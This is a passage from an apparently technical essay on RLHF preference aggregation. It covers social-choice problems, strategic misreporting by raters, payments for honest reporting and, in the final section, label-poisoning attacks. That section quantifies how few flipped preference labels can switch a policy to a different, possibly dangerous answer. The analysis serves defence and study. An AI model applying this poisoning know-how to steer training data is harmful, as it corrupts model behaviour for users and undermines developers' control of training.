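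Sampling error makes the all-or-nothing outcome worse. If 60 percent of the population prefers A, a majority of ten random raters will prefer B about 17 percent of the time, and the raters will split evenly about 20 percent of the time. Distinguishing 51 percent support from an even split takes about 9,600 raters at the 95 percent confidence level. A preference model can reduce this error by using data from similar prompts, but it can't eliminate it.

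### Why a mixed equilibrium is not proportional representation

When a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, the unpenalised equilibrium mixes several responses. This mixture can leave out the response that the largest number of people like best, so it doesn't necessarily give each group a fair share.

Suppose 40 percent of people like response D best and the other 60 percent like it least. Within each group, a third rank the other responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, while D loses to all three by 60 to 40. The equilibrium assigns probability one third to each of A, B and C, and zero to D.

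The policy mixes A, B and C, each the favourite of only 20 percent of people, and never gives D, the favourite of 40 percent. It mixes them because people disagree about how A, B and C compare, and the disagreement over D has no effect on the mixture. If everyone agreed that A was the best of those three, the policy would give only A, and D's supporters would be no better or worse represented.

### Why no smooth payoff matches a target distribution

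Perhaps a different payoff could make the equilibrium proportional. Shi and colleagues tested this idea using a target that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, partly because they thought it unwise to disregard the minority entirely in a 51–49 split. When the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the target policy is

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), summing over all responses y′

With two responses and a 51–49 split, this gives A 51 percent of the time. More generally, the ratio of two responses' target probabilities determines the share of people who prefer one to the other. Any payoff based on that share is therefore a function f of the ratio.

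Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth f makes the target the game's only equilibrium for every possible target. They assume that every response earns the same payoff C against itself, and that neither f nor C depends on the target or on n, the number of possible responses.

The proof starts from a property of unique equilibria. If the target is the only equilibrium and uses every response, it must earn the same amount t against each response the opponent could give:

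Σ π*(i) · α(i, j) = t for every j, summing over i

where α(i, j) is the payoff for response i against response j. This has to remain true when a little probability moves from one response to another, because the result must hold for every target. Working through that condition leaves only payoffs of the form

f(z) = c + d/z, with C = c − d(n − 1)

where z is the ratio π*(i)/π*(j), and c and d are constants. If d is zero, all payoffs are equal and every policy is an equilibrium. If d is not zero, C depends on n, which breaks the assumption.

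Shi and colleagues confirm that a matching game exists if payoffs can depend on n, but nobody knows n for a language model. The resulting game also rewards agreement with the opponent, whereas the aim in the original game was to give the response people prefer. For two responses with a 51–49 target, the first player earns 1 whenever both players give the same response and loses about 1 whenever they differ.

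The theorem applies to games without a KL penalty. Reward-model RLHF can match the target exactly if τ = 1 and the reference policy gives every response equal probability. A game with log-odds as its payoff can do the same under those conditions. But a uniform reference policy is useless for a language model, because most possible strings are gibberish. Xiao and colleagues instead modified the RLHF objective to match the target. So a scalar reward has an advantage over an unpenalised game for one goal, matching a population's preferences.

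The target is itself flawed because it is sensitive to clones. If responses A and B are equally popular, each gets half the probability. Adding an exact copy of A gives each of the three responses a third, so A's content appears two thirds of the time. An unpenalised equilibrium avoids this problem.

### How the equilibrium changes with the population

Even people who accept majority rule may want an outcome that doesn't depend on the exact make-up of the rater pool. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to that make-up. The paper is about choosing among finished models, but the same mathematics applies to choosing among responses.

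In their example, two groups compare three models, and each group splits 80–20 on every pair. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle: model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. The table gives the equilibrium just above and just below an even split between the groups. The last two columns show the chosen mixture's win rate within each group against its strongest opponent there.

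| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst win rate, English | Worst win rate, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, 51% English | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Maximal lottery, 49% English | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| Robust lottery, any mix of groups | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Shifting the population by two percentage points makes model 3 appear half the time instead of never, although English speakers consider it the worst of the three.

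The last row shows the remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose, a robust lottery, which maximises the worst win rate over all opponents and a range of plausible populations. A parameter ρ sets that range as the fraction of the population that could move from one group to another. At ρ = 0 the method returns the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects against every possible mix of groups, which amounts to maximising the result for the worst-off group. The guaranteed win rate can fall below 50 percent because there may be no single lottery that reaches 50 percent against every opponent in every group.

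They tested the method on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models. On votes held back for testing, it improved the worst group's win rate but did slightly worse for the best-served groups. A second test, on a dataset that records raters' ethnicity, showed a similar trade-off.

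Differences in values between language groups are easier to handle in training than differences among people who write identical prompts, because a policy can respond differently to Spanish and English prompts. Khalaf and colleagues did not train a model on a robust objective, so it remains unclear how well the method would work in the harder case.

### Repairs and the information they need

Robust lotteries belong to a wider family of worst-group objectives. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies the idea to reward models and treats the raters as a mixture of groups. Such methods require identifying the groups and their preferences, either from labels or from patterns in the raters' choices.

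The choice of groups matters a lot. The next table returns to the case of two responses, where one group prefers A and the other prefers B, and shows how often each rule gives A.

| Share who prefer A | Unpenalised equilibrium | Robust lottery, ρ = 0.05 | Robust lottery, ρ = 1 | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99% |

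With ρ = 0.05, the robust lottery helps a 49 percent minority but not a 40 percent one. With ρ = 1, it gives a 1 percent minority half of the answers, so anyone who can get the people who share their view recognised as a group gains a great deal of influence, whatever the group's size.

A proportional rule takes group size into account. The simplest version picks a rater at random and gives that person's favourite response. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer leaves something out. They also point to voting rules that choose a small set of options to represent the electorate. A model could present those options in one response, so that each user's answer isn't left to chance.

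A preference game can't implement a proportional rule when there are more than two responses, because pairwise shares don't determine how many people like each response best. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. Now suppose half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every comparison still splits 50–50, but now A is nobody's favourite. A preference model can't distinguish the two populations. Distinguishing them requires collecting several comparisons from each person or asking people directly for their favourite.

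*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds players to the game, but these players are policies and don't represent more people. In the main version, the current policy competes against several of its own earlier versions, and one shared preference model judges them all. If that model predicts that 51 percent of people prefer A to B, then answering A is the best move against any number of opponents. The theoretical guarantees apply only to this version. It also seems to help training. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 52.3 percent on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, against 48.0 percent for the best two-player method in the comparison.

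A second version gives each player its own preference model, which comes closer to representing different groups. Wu and colleagues state that this version has no equilibrium guarantee. They tested it with three existing reward models in place of people who disagree, and trained one policy for each. The three policies scored between 50.3 and 51.2 percent on Arena-Hard, slightly below the version with a shared judge. The experiment did not measure whether any group of people was better served, and a developer would still have to decide which policy each user gets.

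An ensemble preserves disagreement among raters by learning several reward models instead of one. Developers usually sort raters into clusters, by demographics or by their choices, and fit a reward model to each. In 2025, Halpern and colleagues described an alternative that needs no clusters and fits a small set of reward models whose weighted votes reproduce the share of raters who preferred each answer in a pair. In the 51–49 case, models with 51 percent of the weight would score A higher and the rest would score B higher. The system could then follow a randomly chosen reward model, show several answers, look for a consensus statement, or use the reward model that best fits the user.

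Without information about individual raters, though, an ensemble has the same ambiguity as the game. In the example where every comparison splits 50–50, an ensemble favouring A and C would fit the data perfectly, and so would one favouring B and C. Personalising the model for each user avoids the need for a single compromise, but it requires data about that user. Halpern and colleagues note that it also risks reinforcing what people already believe.

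### The case for majority rule

Answering in proportion to people's preferences satisfies fewer of them than always giving the majority's answer. If 70 percent of people prefer A, always answering A satisfies 70 percent. Answering A 70 percent of the time satisfies only 58 percent on average, because the other answers satisfy 30 percent. Proportional answering is worse still when only one answer is correct or safe, because a model that matched its raters would give a false answer 10 percent of the time if 10 percent of them preferred it.

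Majority rule also treats people equally without requiring information about who they are. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when a rule must choose between two options or declare a tie, majority rule is the only one that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any one voter break a tie. It doesn't require anyone to decide which groups deserve protection, and people can't gain by redrawing group boundaries. Majority preferences also support the best average-utility guarantee available from a single comparison per person.

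A majority also does not always impose one side's view. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer a traditional answer, 40 percent a balanced one and 30 percent a secular one, and both outer groups rank the balanced answer second. The balanced answer beats each of the others by 70 to 30, so the equilibrium always gives the balanced answer. A proportional rule would give one of the two extremes 60 percent of the time. The five-country survey suggests that this pattern may be common, since scores clustered near the middle. But those scores are averages over many prompts, so someone who chose opposite extremes on different questions would also appear balanced.

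These arguments are strongest when people win on some questions and lose on others. Suppose 100 prompts each split raters 51–49. If the splits are unrelated, nearly everyone gets their preferred answer about half the time, but if the same 49 percent lose every time, they never get it. The pairwise shares, and therefore the preference game, are the same in both cases. Detecting a permanent minority requires data that link each rater's choices across prompts, which PRISM and Community Alignment provide and HH does not.

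### Who belongs in the electorate

Every rule discussed so far takes the population as given. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country prefer A to B, and 30 percent do in another. If both countries count equally, A wins with 55 percent. If the second country has three times as many people and every person counts equally, A gets 42.5 percent and B wins. The unpenalised equilibrium switches from always giving A to always giving B, even though each person's preference is the same in both cases.

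Collecting preference data requires choosing how much weight each group gets. Kirk and colleagues found that, outside Britain and the United States, most of the workers available on their recruitment platform were in Europe and North America, so they set quotas to balance the regions. The quotas give regions about equal weight regardless of population, whereas without them the weights would have depended on the platform's membership. Kirk and colleagues also recruited large representative samples in Britain and the United States, which tilts the dataset as a whole towards those two countries.

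Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone the system will affect. Developers could draw a representative sample of these people, using methods designed for citizens' assemblies. They could also let those affected elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals may also have a stake and would need others to speak for them. These proposals improve on hiring whoever is available, but someone must first decide who is affected and how much weight they get. For example, someone who uses a model every day has a different stake from someone who reads a news article it helped to write.

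A better objective can't determine whose preferences should count. Comparing two electorates by how satisfied people are with the results requires a list of the people whose satisfaction counts, and putting the question to a vote requires a list of voters. For a model with users in many countries, someone has to choose whether to give equal weight to each country, each user or each person affected before anyone can calculate a payoff.

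## When raters misreport to steer the model

Raters who want to influence a model may have reason to report preferences they don't hold. The preference game doesn't discourage this, because its players are policies. Raters submit their labels before the game starts, and the equilibrium condition doesn't rule out that they could have gotten a model they like better by labeling differently.

What would discourage misreporting is a strategyproof rule, under which no rater can gain by reporting a false preference, whatever the other raters report.

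### What voting theory rules out

When there are only two possible responses, a rater gains nothing by misreporting, because choosing the response they prefer can only raise its probability. This is true in both preference games and reward-model RLHF. With three or more responses, misreporting can benefit a rater.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. Suppose raters may submit any ranking, and a rule picks one response from at least three that can win. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one fixed rater.

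The equilibrium policy of a preference game may be a mixture of responses, which the theorem doesn't cover. Gibbard extended the theorem to randomised rules in 1977, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) explain in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. Every strategyproof randomised rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single rater's report or choose between only two fixed responses. If the rule must also never give a response that every rater ranks below the same other response, only random dictatorships remain. A random dictatorship draws a rater with fixed probabilities and gives that rater's favourite response. With equal probabilities, it is the simplest proportional rule.

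The unpenalised equilibrium always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, even when some raters have another favourite, so it is not a random dictatorship and therefore not strategyproof. Developers also couldn't switch to the proportional rule using the same data, because pairwise shares aren't enough to compute it.

Random dictatorships also miss compromises. If 100 raters each have a different favourite but all rank the same response second, a random dictatorship never gives that response, whereas the equilibrium policy always does. Finding such compromises requires giving up strategyproofness.

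### A lie that pays in a cycle

Suppose 11 raters rank three responses. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and four rank them C, A, B. A beats B by eight votes to three, B beats C by seven to four, and C beats A by seven to four. The equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so A and B each get 3/11 and C gets 5/11.

Now one rater whose true ranking is A, B, C reports B, A, C instead. A's lead over B falls from five votes to three, which makes all three margins equal, so each response gets probability 1/3. The probability of the rater's favourite, A, rises from 27 to 33 percent, and that of their least favourite, C, falls from 45 to 33 percent, so the rater is better off under any utilities that fit their true ranking.

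Oddly, the rater lies by voting for B over their own favourite, A. C's probability depends on how strongly A beats B. A large lead makes A a better choice for the opponent, which makes C more useful because C beats A. Shrinking the lead therefore lowers C's probability.

The lie also changes only one comparison, so asking each person for a single comparison doesn't prevent it. A rater shown only A and B would gain in the same way by choosing B.

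To benefit from lying, a rater needs some knowledge of what other raters will do. If two of the A, B, C raters lie, the probabilities become 3/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 1/7 for C, which is even better for them. If three lie, B beats A by six votes to five and becomes the Condorcet winner, so the policy always answers B. For a rater who values A at 1, B at 0.3 and C at 0, that outcome is worth 0.30, less than the 0.35 from reporting honestly.

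A single rater's influence also shrinks as the number of raters grows. With 11,000 raters in the same proportions, one liar lowers C's probability by about 0.01 percentage points, and 1,000 raters would have to tell the same lie to have the effect of one liar among 11.

A KL penalty weakens the incentive to lie. The table shows the same example with a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. The lie always produces an even three-way split. The last column assumes that the liar values A at 1 and C at 0.

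| Penalty τ | A if all are honest | B if all are honest | C if all are honest | The lie pays if B is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.3% | 45.5% | 0 (it always pays) |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 25.6% | 38.8% | about 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 36.1% | 29.1% | 34.8% | about 0.7 |
| 1 | 34.3% | 32.3% | 33.4% | about 0.9 |

When the penalty is very strong, each label moves a little probability towards the response the rater chose, so a rater who misreports moves it towards the response they like less. Raters therefore do best by answering honestly, unless they are nearly indifferent between the two responses. But a penalty this strong also means the policy hardly responds to preferences.

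### Partial protection when there is a Condorcet winner

Lying is harder when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others head to head. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) assumes that a rater comparing two lotteries prefers the one more likely to give the better response when one response is drawn from each. By this standard, no single rater can gain by lying when the honest reports have a Condorcet winner. The lie may produce a mixture, but the liar's chance of getting a response they prefer to the winner is never greater than their chance of getting one they like less.

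This follows from counting votes. Call the winner W. Every rival trails W by at least one vote. If the liar truly prefers a rival to W, they already vote for it and can't help it further, so it still trails. If they truly prefer W to a rival, they can switch sides, which moves the margin by two votes and puts that rival ahead by at most one. The new equilibrium must at least tie with W, so it must give the rivals the liar ranks below W at least as much probability as those they rank above W. If W leads every rival by three votes or more, one rater's lie can't change the equilibrium.

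This protection doesn't account for how much raters care. Suppose A is a traditional answer to some question, B a balanced one and C a secular one. Three raters rank them A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, B, A. B beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the policy always answers B. The first rater then reports A, C, B, pretending to prefer the secular answer to the balanced one. Now A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, and the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

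The liar is exactly as likely to get something better than B as something worse, and the guarantee covers only those odds. But if A is worth 1 to them, B 0.1 and C 0, lying raises their expected utility from 0.10 to 0.37. With C still worth 0, lying helps them whenever B is worth less than half as much as A.

The protection also holds only when a single rater lies, not when a group does. Suppose 40 percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 30 percent rank them B, A, C, and 30 percent rank them C, B, A. B is again the Condorcet winner. If everyone in the first group reports A, C, B, the equilibrium becomes 40 percent A, 40 percent B and 20 percent C. The liars now get A, which they prefer to B, twice as often as C, which they like less than B.

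*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a more extreme case with three groups, each of which has a favourite response and is indifferent between the other two. Suppose A's group is one percentage point larger than a third of the population, B's is one point smaller, and C's is exactly a third. If everyone reports honestly, A is the Condorcet winner by a tiny margin. If C's supporters all claim to prefer B to A, despite being indifferent, C's probability rises from 0 to 94 percent. That probability approaches 100 percent as the groups approach equal size.

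Measured by win rate, the damage in that example is small, because the three responses were nearly tied and the new policy loses to A only slightly more than half the time under people's true preferences. More generally, if a share ε of raters lie and all raters have equal weight, no pairwise share moves by more than ε, so no rival can beat the unpenalised equilibrium policy with probability above 1/2 + ε under true preferences. This limits how far the policy can depart from majority preferences, but a small group can still change which response people get when the responses are nearly tied.

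### Whether another rule could prevent it

A different way of resolving cycles would not solve the problem. Brandt, Lederer and Romen give a short proof that no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof, and the traditional, balanced and secular answers can illustrate it. After the lie, the three reported rankings form a symmetrical cycle. Any rule must give at least one answer some probability, and one rater ranks that answer first. If that rater's true ranking has the other two answers in the opposite order to the reported one, the honest reports have a Condorcet winner that is not the rater's favourite. The rater can then give the favourite a chance only by lying, which is worth the risk to a rater who cares enough about it.

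That proof counts a lie as successful if it raises expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits the rater's ranking. A less demanding standard compares one draw from each lottery. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that with four or more responses, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof by that standard either. Their proof covers any odd number of raters from five upwards. With three responses, a rule can meet the standard by choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picking among all three with equal probability.

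Dropping Condorcet consistency to prevent misreporting can greatly reduce the chance of choosing the response that beats all the others. Brandt, Lederer and Romen show that a rule that is strategyproof under the expected-utility standard can guarantee this response, the Condorcet winner, a probability of at most 2/m, where m is the number of responses. With 20 responses, the Condorcet winner might appear only 10 percent of the time.

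In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) use an even weaker test, which a rule fails only if some lie benefits a rater under every set of utilities that fits the rater's ranking. The equilibrium still fails, as the 11-rater example shows. Brandt and Lederer also prove that with five or more responses, any rule that passes the test, uses only majority margins and treats all responses alike will sometimes give a response that everyone ranks below another. One such rule gives the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks any response at random. To use it with a language model, developers would first need a shortlist of acceptable answers.

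A more practical option is to limit what raters can report. If the number of raters is odd and every set of reports they are allowed to submit has a Condorcet winner, then always choosing that winner is strategyproof. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) study this case in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*. To replace a winner W with another response, V, a rater would have to make V beat W by misreporting. Only a rater who truly prefers W to V could do this, since the others already vote for V over W, and that rater would be worse off with V.

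Answers that fall along a single scale can meet this condition. If every rater has a favourite point and likes answers less the further they are from it, the Condorcet winner is the median rater's favourite. Exaggerating one's position doesn't move the median. The rater who favoured the traditional answer succeeded only by ranking the balanced answer last, which nobody with a consistent position on the scale would do. Developers could prevent that lie by asking raters where they stand, or by rejecting rankings that don't fit the scale.

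This works only for questions that have one agreed scale. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch also prove that allowing a much wider range of reports leaves essentially only random dictatorships.

### How the game compares with reward-based methods

Reward-model RLHF is also open to manipulation, sometimes more so. Kim and colleagues describe a population in which 30 percent rank three responses A, B, C, 45 percent rank them B, A, C, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. A has the highest average win rate and is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25. If the 45 percent falsely rank A last, reporting B, C, A, then A's average win rate falls and B comes first. The table applies the same lie to two other rules, including one that Kim and colleagues propose.

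| Rule | A, B, C if all are honest | A, B, C after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, no KL penalty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Equilibrium, no KL penalty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Proposal by Kim and colleagues | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

The raters who misreport get what they want under the reward maximiser, but under the equilibrium they get a gamble, because B still loses to A in a direct comparison. The gamble is worth taking only if they value A less than 80 percent as much as B.

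Kim and colleagues propose giving each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other response. This method needs only pairwise win rates, so it could use the same preference model as the game. A group that makes up a share w of raters cannot raise its favourite response's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying.

They also compared the rules using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they sampled 100,000 comparisons and measured how much a group with the same favourite film could raise that film's probability by lying. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points for reward-model RLHF, 1.2 points for the preference game, and less than 0.1 points for a version of their own rule that leans slightly towards majority favourites. This is the best evidence here that the game reduces the incentive to lie, though it comes from one dataset and an average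 can hide cases like the 94 percent example. However, the basic form of their rule beat a randomly chosen film only 60 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the game.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies methods that learn a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. In one example, a response has two features, and each of two raters values a different one. Response A scores 1/2 on both features. Response B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, the method picks A, which has the higher average reward, and each rater gets 1/2. But the first rater can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. A then appears worthless to them, so the method switches to B, and the first rater gets 3/4 while the second gets nothing.

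Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one such method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

This result doesn't carry over directly to preference games, which count votes instead of adding up reported rewards. In the example with two features, the first rater already prefers B and can do no more than vote for it, and honest voting produces a tie. A rater can't move any pairwise share by more than their own weight in the data by exaggerating.

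A milder form of exaggeration does carry over. When two responses differ in reward by 1/4, an honest rater in the Bradley–Terry model chooses the better one only 56 percent of the time, but a rater who wants more influence can choose it every time. If everyone does this, the comparisons no longer show how strongly people feel, which weakens the average-utility guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the equilibrium.

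Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, or 1 percent for 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and makes no assumption about how the method turns labels into a policy. The same limit would therefore apply to a preference game made strategyproof, at least if it had to work for every possible set of raters.

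Their remedy accepts a small incentive to lie and assumes more about the raters. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Someone whose value is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it, for the same reason as on a single scale. The gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

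The guarantee requires that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that the policy can adjust each feature independently, and that every rater's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. It also requires a lot of data, because one part of the bound on lost utility grows as k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

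Developers can't apply this method directly to a preference game, because a preference model doesn't distinguish between raters. They would have to collect enough comparisons from each person to fit an individual reward model, and they would then no longer be solving a preference game.

### Paying raters to be honest

Another approach keeps the same aggregation rule but pays raters in a way that rewards honesty. These schemes, called peer prediction, compare each rater's report with other raters' reports because nobody can check a preference against the truth.

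Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design such a payment for pairwise comparisons. Suppose a rater compares A with B. The scheme finds one colleague who compared a third response, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. If the rater chose A, A is probably good and B is probably poor, so C is more likely to win against B than against A. The payment is

sᵢ · sⱼ − sᵢ · sₖ

Here sᵢ is +1 if the rater chose A and −1 if they chose B. One colleague's report, sⱼ, compares C with B, and another's, sₖ, compares C with A. Each is +1 if that colleague chose C and −1 otherwise. For example, if 70 percent of people prefer C to B and 40 percent prefer C to A, choosing A earns 0.6 on average and choosing B loses 0.6.

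Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium among the raters, and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays them more. The scheme needs at most six times as many comparisons as developers would otherwise collect. On existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music, honest reports earned more than false ones, even though the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

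One of those assumptions fits preference games poorly. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by an even larger margin, which rules out cycles. In the 11-rater example, 4 of 11 raters prefer C to B and 7 of 11 prefer C to A, so a rater loses 6/11 on average by choosing A over B and earns 6/11 by choosing B. A rater who knew these figures would earn more by telling the same lie that steers the equilibrium.

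Raters who sincerely hold minority views are a problem even when preferences contain no cycles. In the model, disagreement is noise around a shared sense of quality, so a rater's own preference helps predict what others will report. A rater who knows that most people disagree with them can expect to lose money by reporting honestly. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a 2022 survey of methods in which people assess one another, notes that payments for truthful reports are of little use when the reports are entirely subjective. Many of the preferences that matter for alignment are subjective in this way.

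Most payment schemes also guarantee only that honesty maximises a rater's average score. Real payments often depend on the score in other ways, such as a bonus for passing a threshold, and a rater might then earn more by lying. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, observe that no existing scheme rules this out without strong assumptions. They propose one that does for reports with two possible values, such as a single comparison.

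To deter misreporting, a payment has to outweigh what the rater hopes to gain from steering the model. Chen and colleagues assume that raters care only about money, which leaves out the people most likely to lie for political or commercial reasons. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and designed their median method to work without them.

### Evidence about real raters

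Concern about strategic raters is based on theory and simulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues say raters might amplify narratives they favour, but they did not observe this. Kim and colleagues calculated what groups of film viewers could gain by lying, and Chen and colleagues calculated what false reports would earn. None of these studies observed raters misreporting to steer a language model, so they can't show how common it is.

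The more elaborate lies are probably rare. To tell one, a rater has to care about the finished model, know roughly how other people will vote, and guess which responses will compete. A paid worker who sees two responses to an unfamiliar prompt usually knows none of this. Such lies are easier for an organised group that can coordinate its labels on a well-known controversy, or when the pool of raters is as small as it was for the HH dataset.

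Such lies would also be hard to detect. In the 11-rater example, the false report that B is better than A matches the honest opinion of three other raters. A developer who discarded labels that disagreed with the majority would remove those three people's preferences along with the lie.

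## When preference labels are poisoned

A rater who misreports to steer the model wants an answer they like, and the gain has to be worth the risk. An attacker may want any outcome, including an answer that every honest rater ranks last, misbehaviour on a single topic, or simply a worse model. An attacker may also control many accounts, or edit the dataset after honest raters have finished. Strategyproof rules and payments for honesty offer little protection against attackers, because both work by making honest reporting more attractive to someone with ordinary motives. Protection depends instead on how far a given number of false labels can move the policy.

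### How false labels reach the equilibrium

False labels affect the equilibrium only by changing the recorded share of raters who prefer one response to another. Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 51 choose A. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always outputs A. If an attacker flips two of those 51 labels, B leads by 51 to 49 and the policy always outputs B.

A scalar reward fitted to the same labels is just as fragile. The gap between the two rewards goes from 0.04 to −0.04, so a policy that maximises reward also switches entirely from one response to the other. The table shows how often the policy from each method answers A, assuming the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

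| Penalty τ | Game, honest labels | Game, two flipped | Reward model, honest labels | Reward model, two flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 59.9% | 40.1% |

With the same penalty, the reward-trained policy moves further, but developers can again offset this with a stronger penalty. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that the penalised equilibrium moves at most in proportion to the change in pairwise preferences, by a factor that depends on the penalty strength τ. With two responses, each percentage-point drop in A's share of the labels lowers A's probability under the policy by at most 1/(4τ) points, which is 2.5 points at τ = 0.1 and 25 at τ = 0.01.

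When preferences form a cycle, even the unpenalised equilibrium changes smoothly at first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 65 labels to 35, so each response gets a third of the probability. Flipping two labels from A to B lowers C's probability to 30 percent and raises the other two to 35 percent each. After 14 flips, C is down to 3 percent, and A and B have 48 percent each. After 16 flips, B beats both others and the policy always answers B. A reward maximiser always answers B after just one flip, because the three responses start with equal rewards and the flip gives B the highest.

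When there is a Condorcet winner, either method can be the more fragile. The next table gives two sets of labels, with 100 labels for each pair, and how many must be flipped to make an unpenalised policy switch from always answering A to always answering B.

| A against B | A against C | B against C | Flips needed, reward maximiser | Flips needed, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 60–40 | 65–35 | 3 | 6 |
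| 51–49 | 90–10 | 60–40 | 17 | 2 |

In the first row, B beats C so often that its average win rate, and therefore its reward, is already close to A's. In the second row, A's large lead over C protects its lead in reward, but the equilibrium depends on the narrow contest between A and B.

The game protects large majorities well. If 90 of 100 raters prefer A to B, an attacker has to flip 41 labels to make B win. If an attacker can flip up to k labels on a pair, developers can trust the majority only when its lead is greater than 2k. As with misreporting, reversing a narrow majority lowers the win rate only slightly, but it can still do serious harm if B is a dangerous answer that nearly half of the raters failed to recognise as dangerous.

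These figures count flips per pair. Two flipped labels are a negligible share of a dataset with a million comparisons, but they can change which response wins when raters are closely split. On a topic that honest raters rarely cover, an attacker could supply most of the labels.

### Why random errors do less harm

Studies of noisy labels can make preference training look safer than it is. Suppose every label has the same probability q of being flipped. A true share p then becomes q + (1 − 2q)p, so at q = 0.3 a 60 percent majority shrinks to 54 percent. Every margin shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2q. The unpenalised equilibrium depends only on the relative sizes of the margins, so with enough labels it stays the same, with or without a cycle. The order of the average win rates doesn't change either, so a reward maximiser is equally safe. At q = 0.3, raters must supply about six times as many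 labels to establish which response has the majority. If there is a KL penalty, this noise also has the same effect on the game as making τ 2.5 times larger.

Experiments with reward models are consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models lose little accuracy until 30 to 40 percent of labels are flipped, although their confidence drifts towards 50 percent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that its predicted scaling trend persists when noise changes 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), raising the share of flipped labels from 10 to 20 percent lowered the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, from 24.9 to 23.1.

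Label errors that follow a pattern are harder to average out than random ones, and an attacker's errors follow a pattern by design. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on response length. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20 percent, a defence that explicitly models label noise did worse than plain DPO.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

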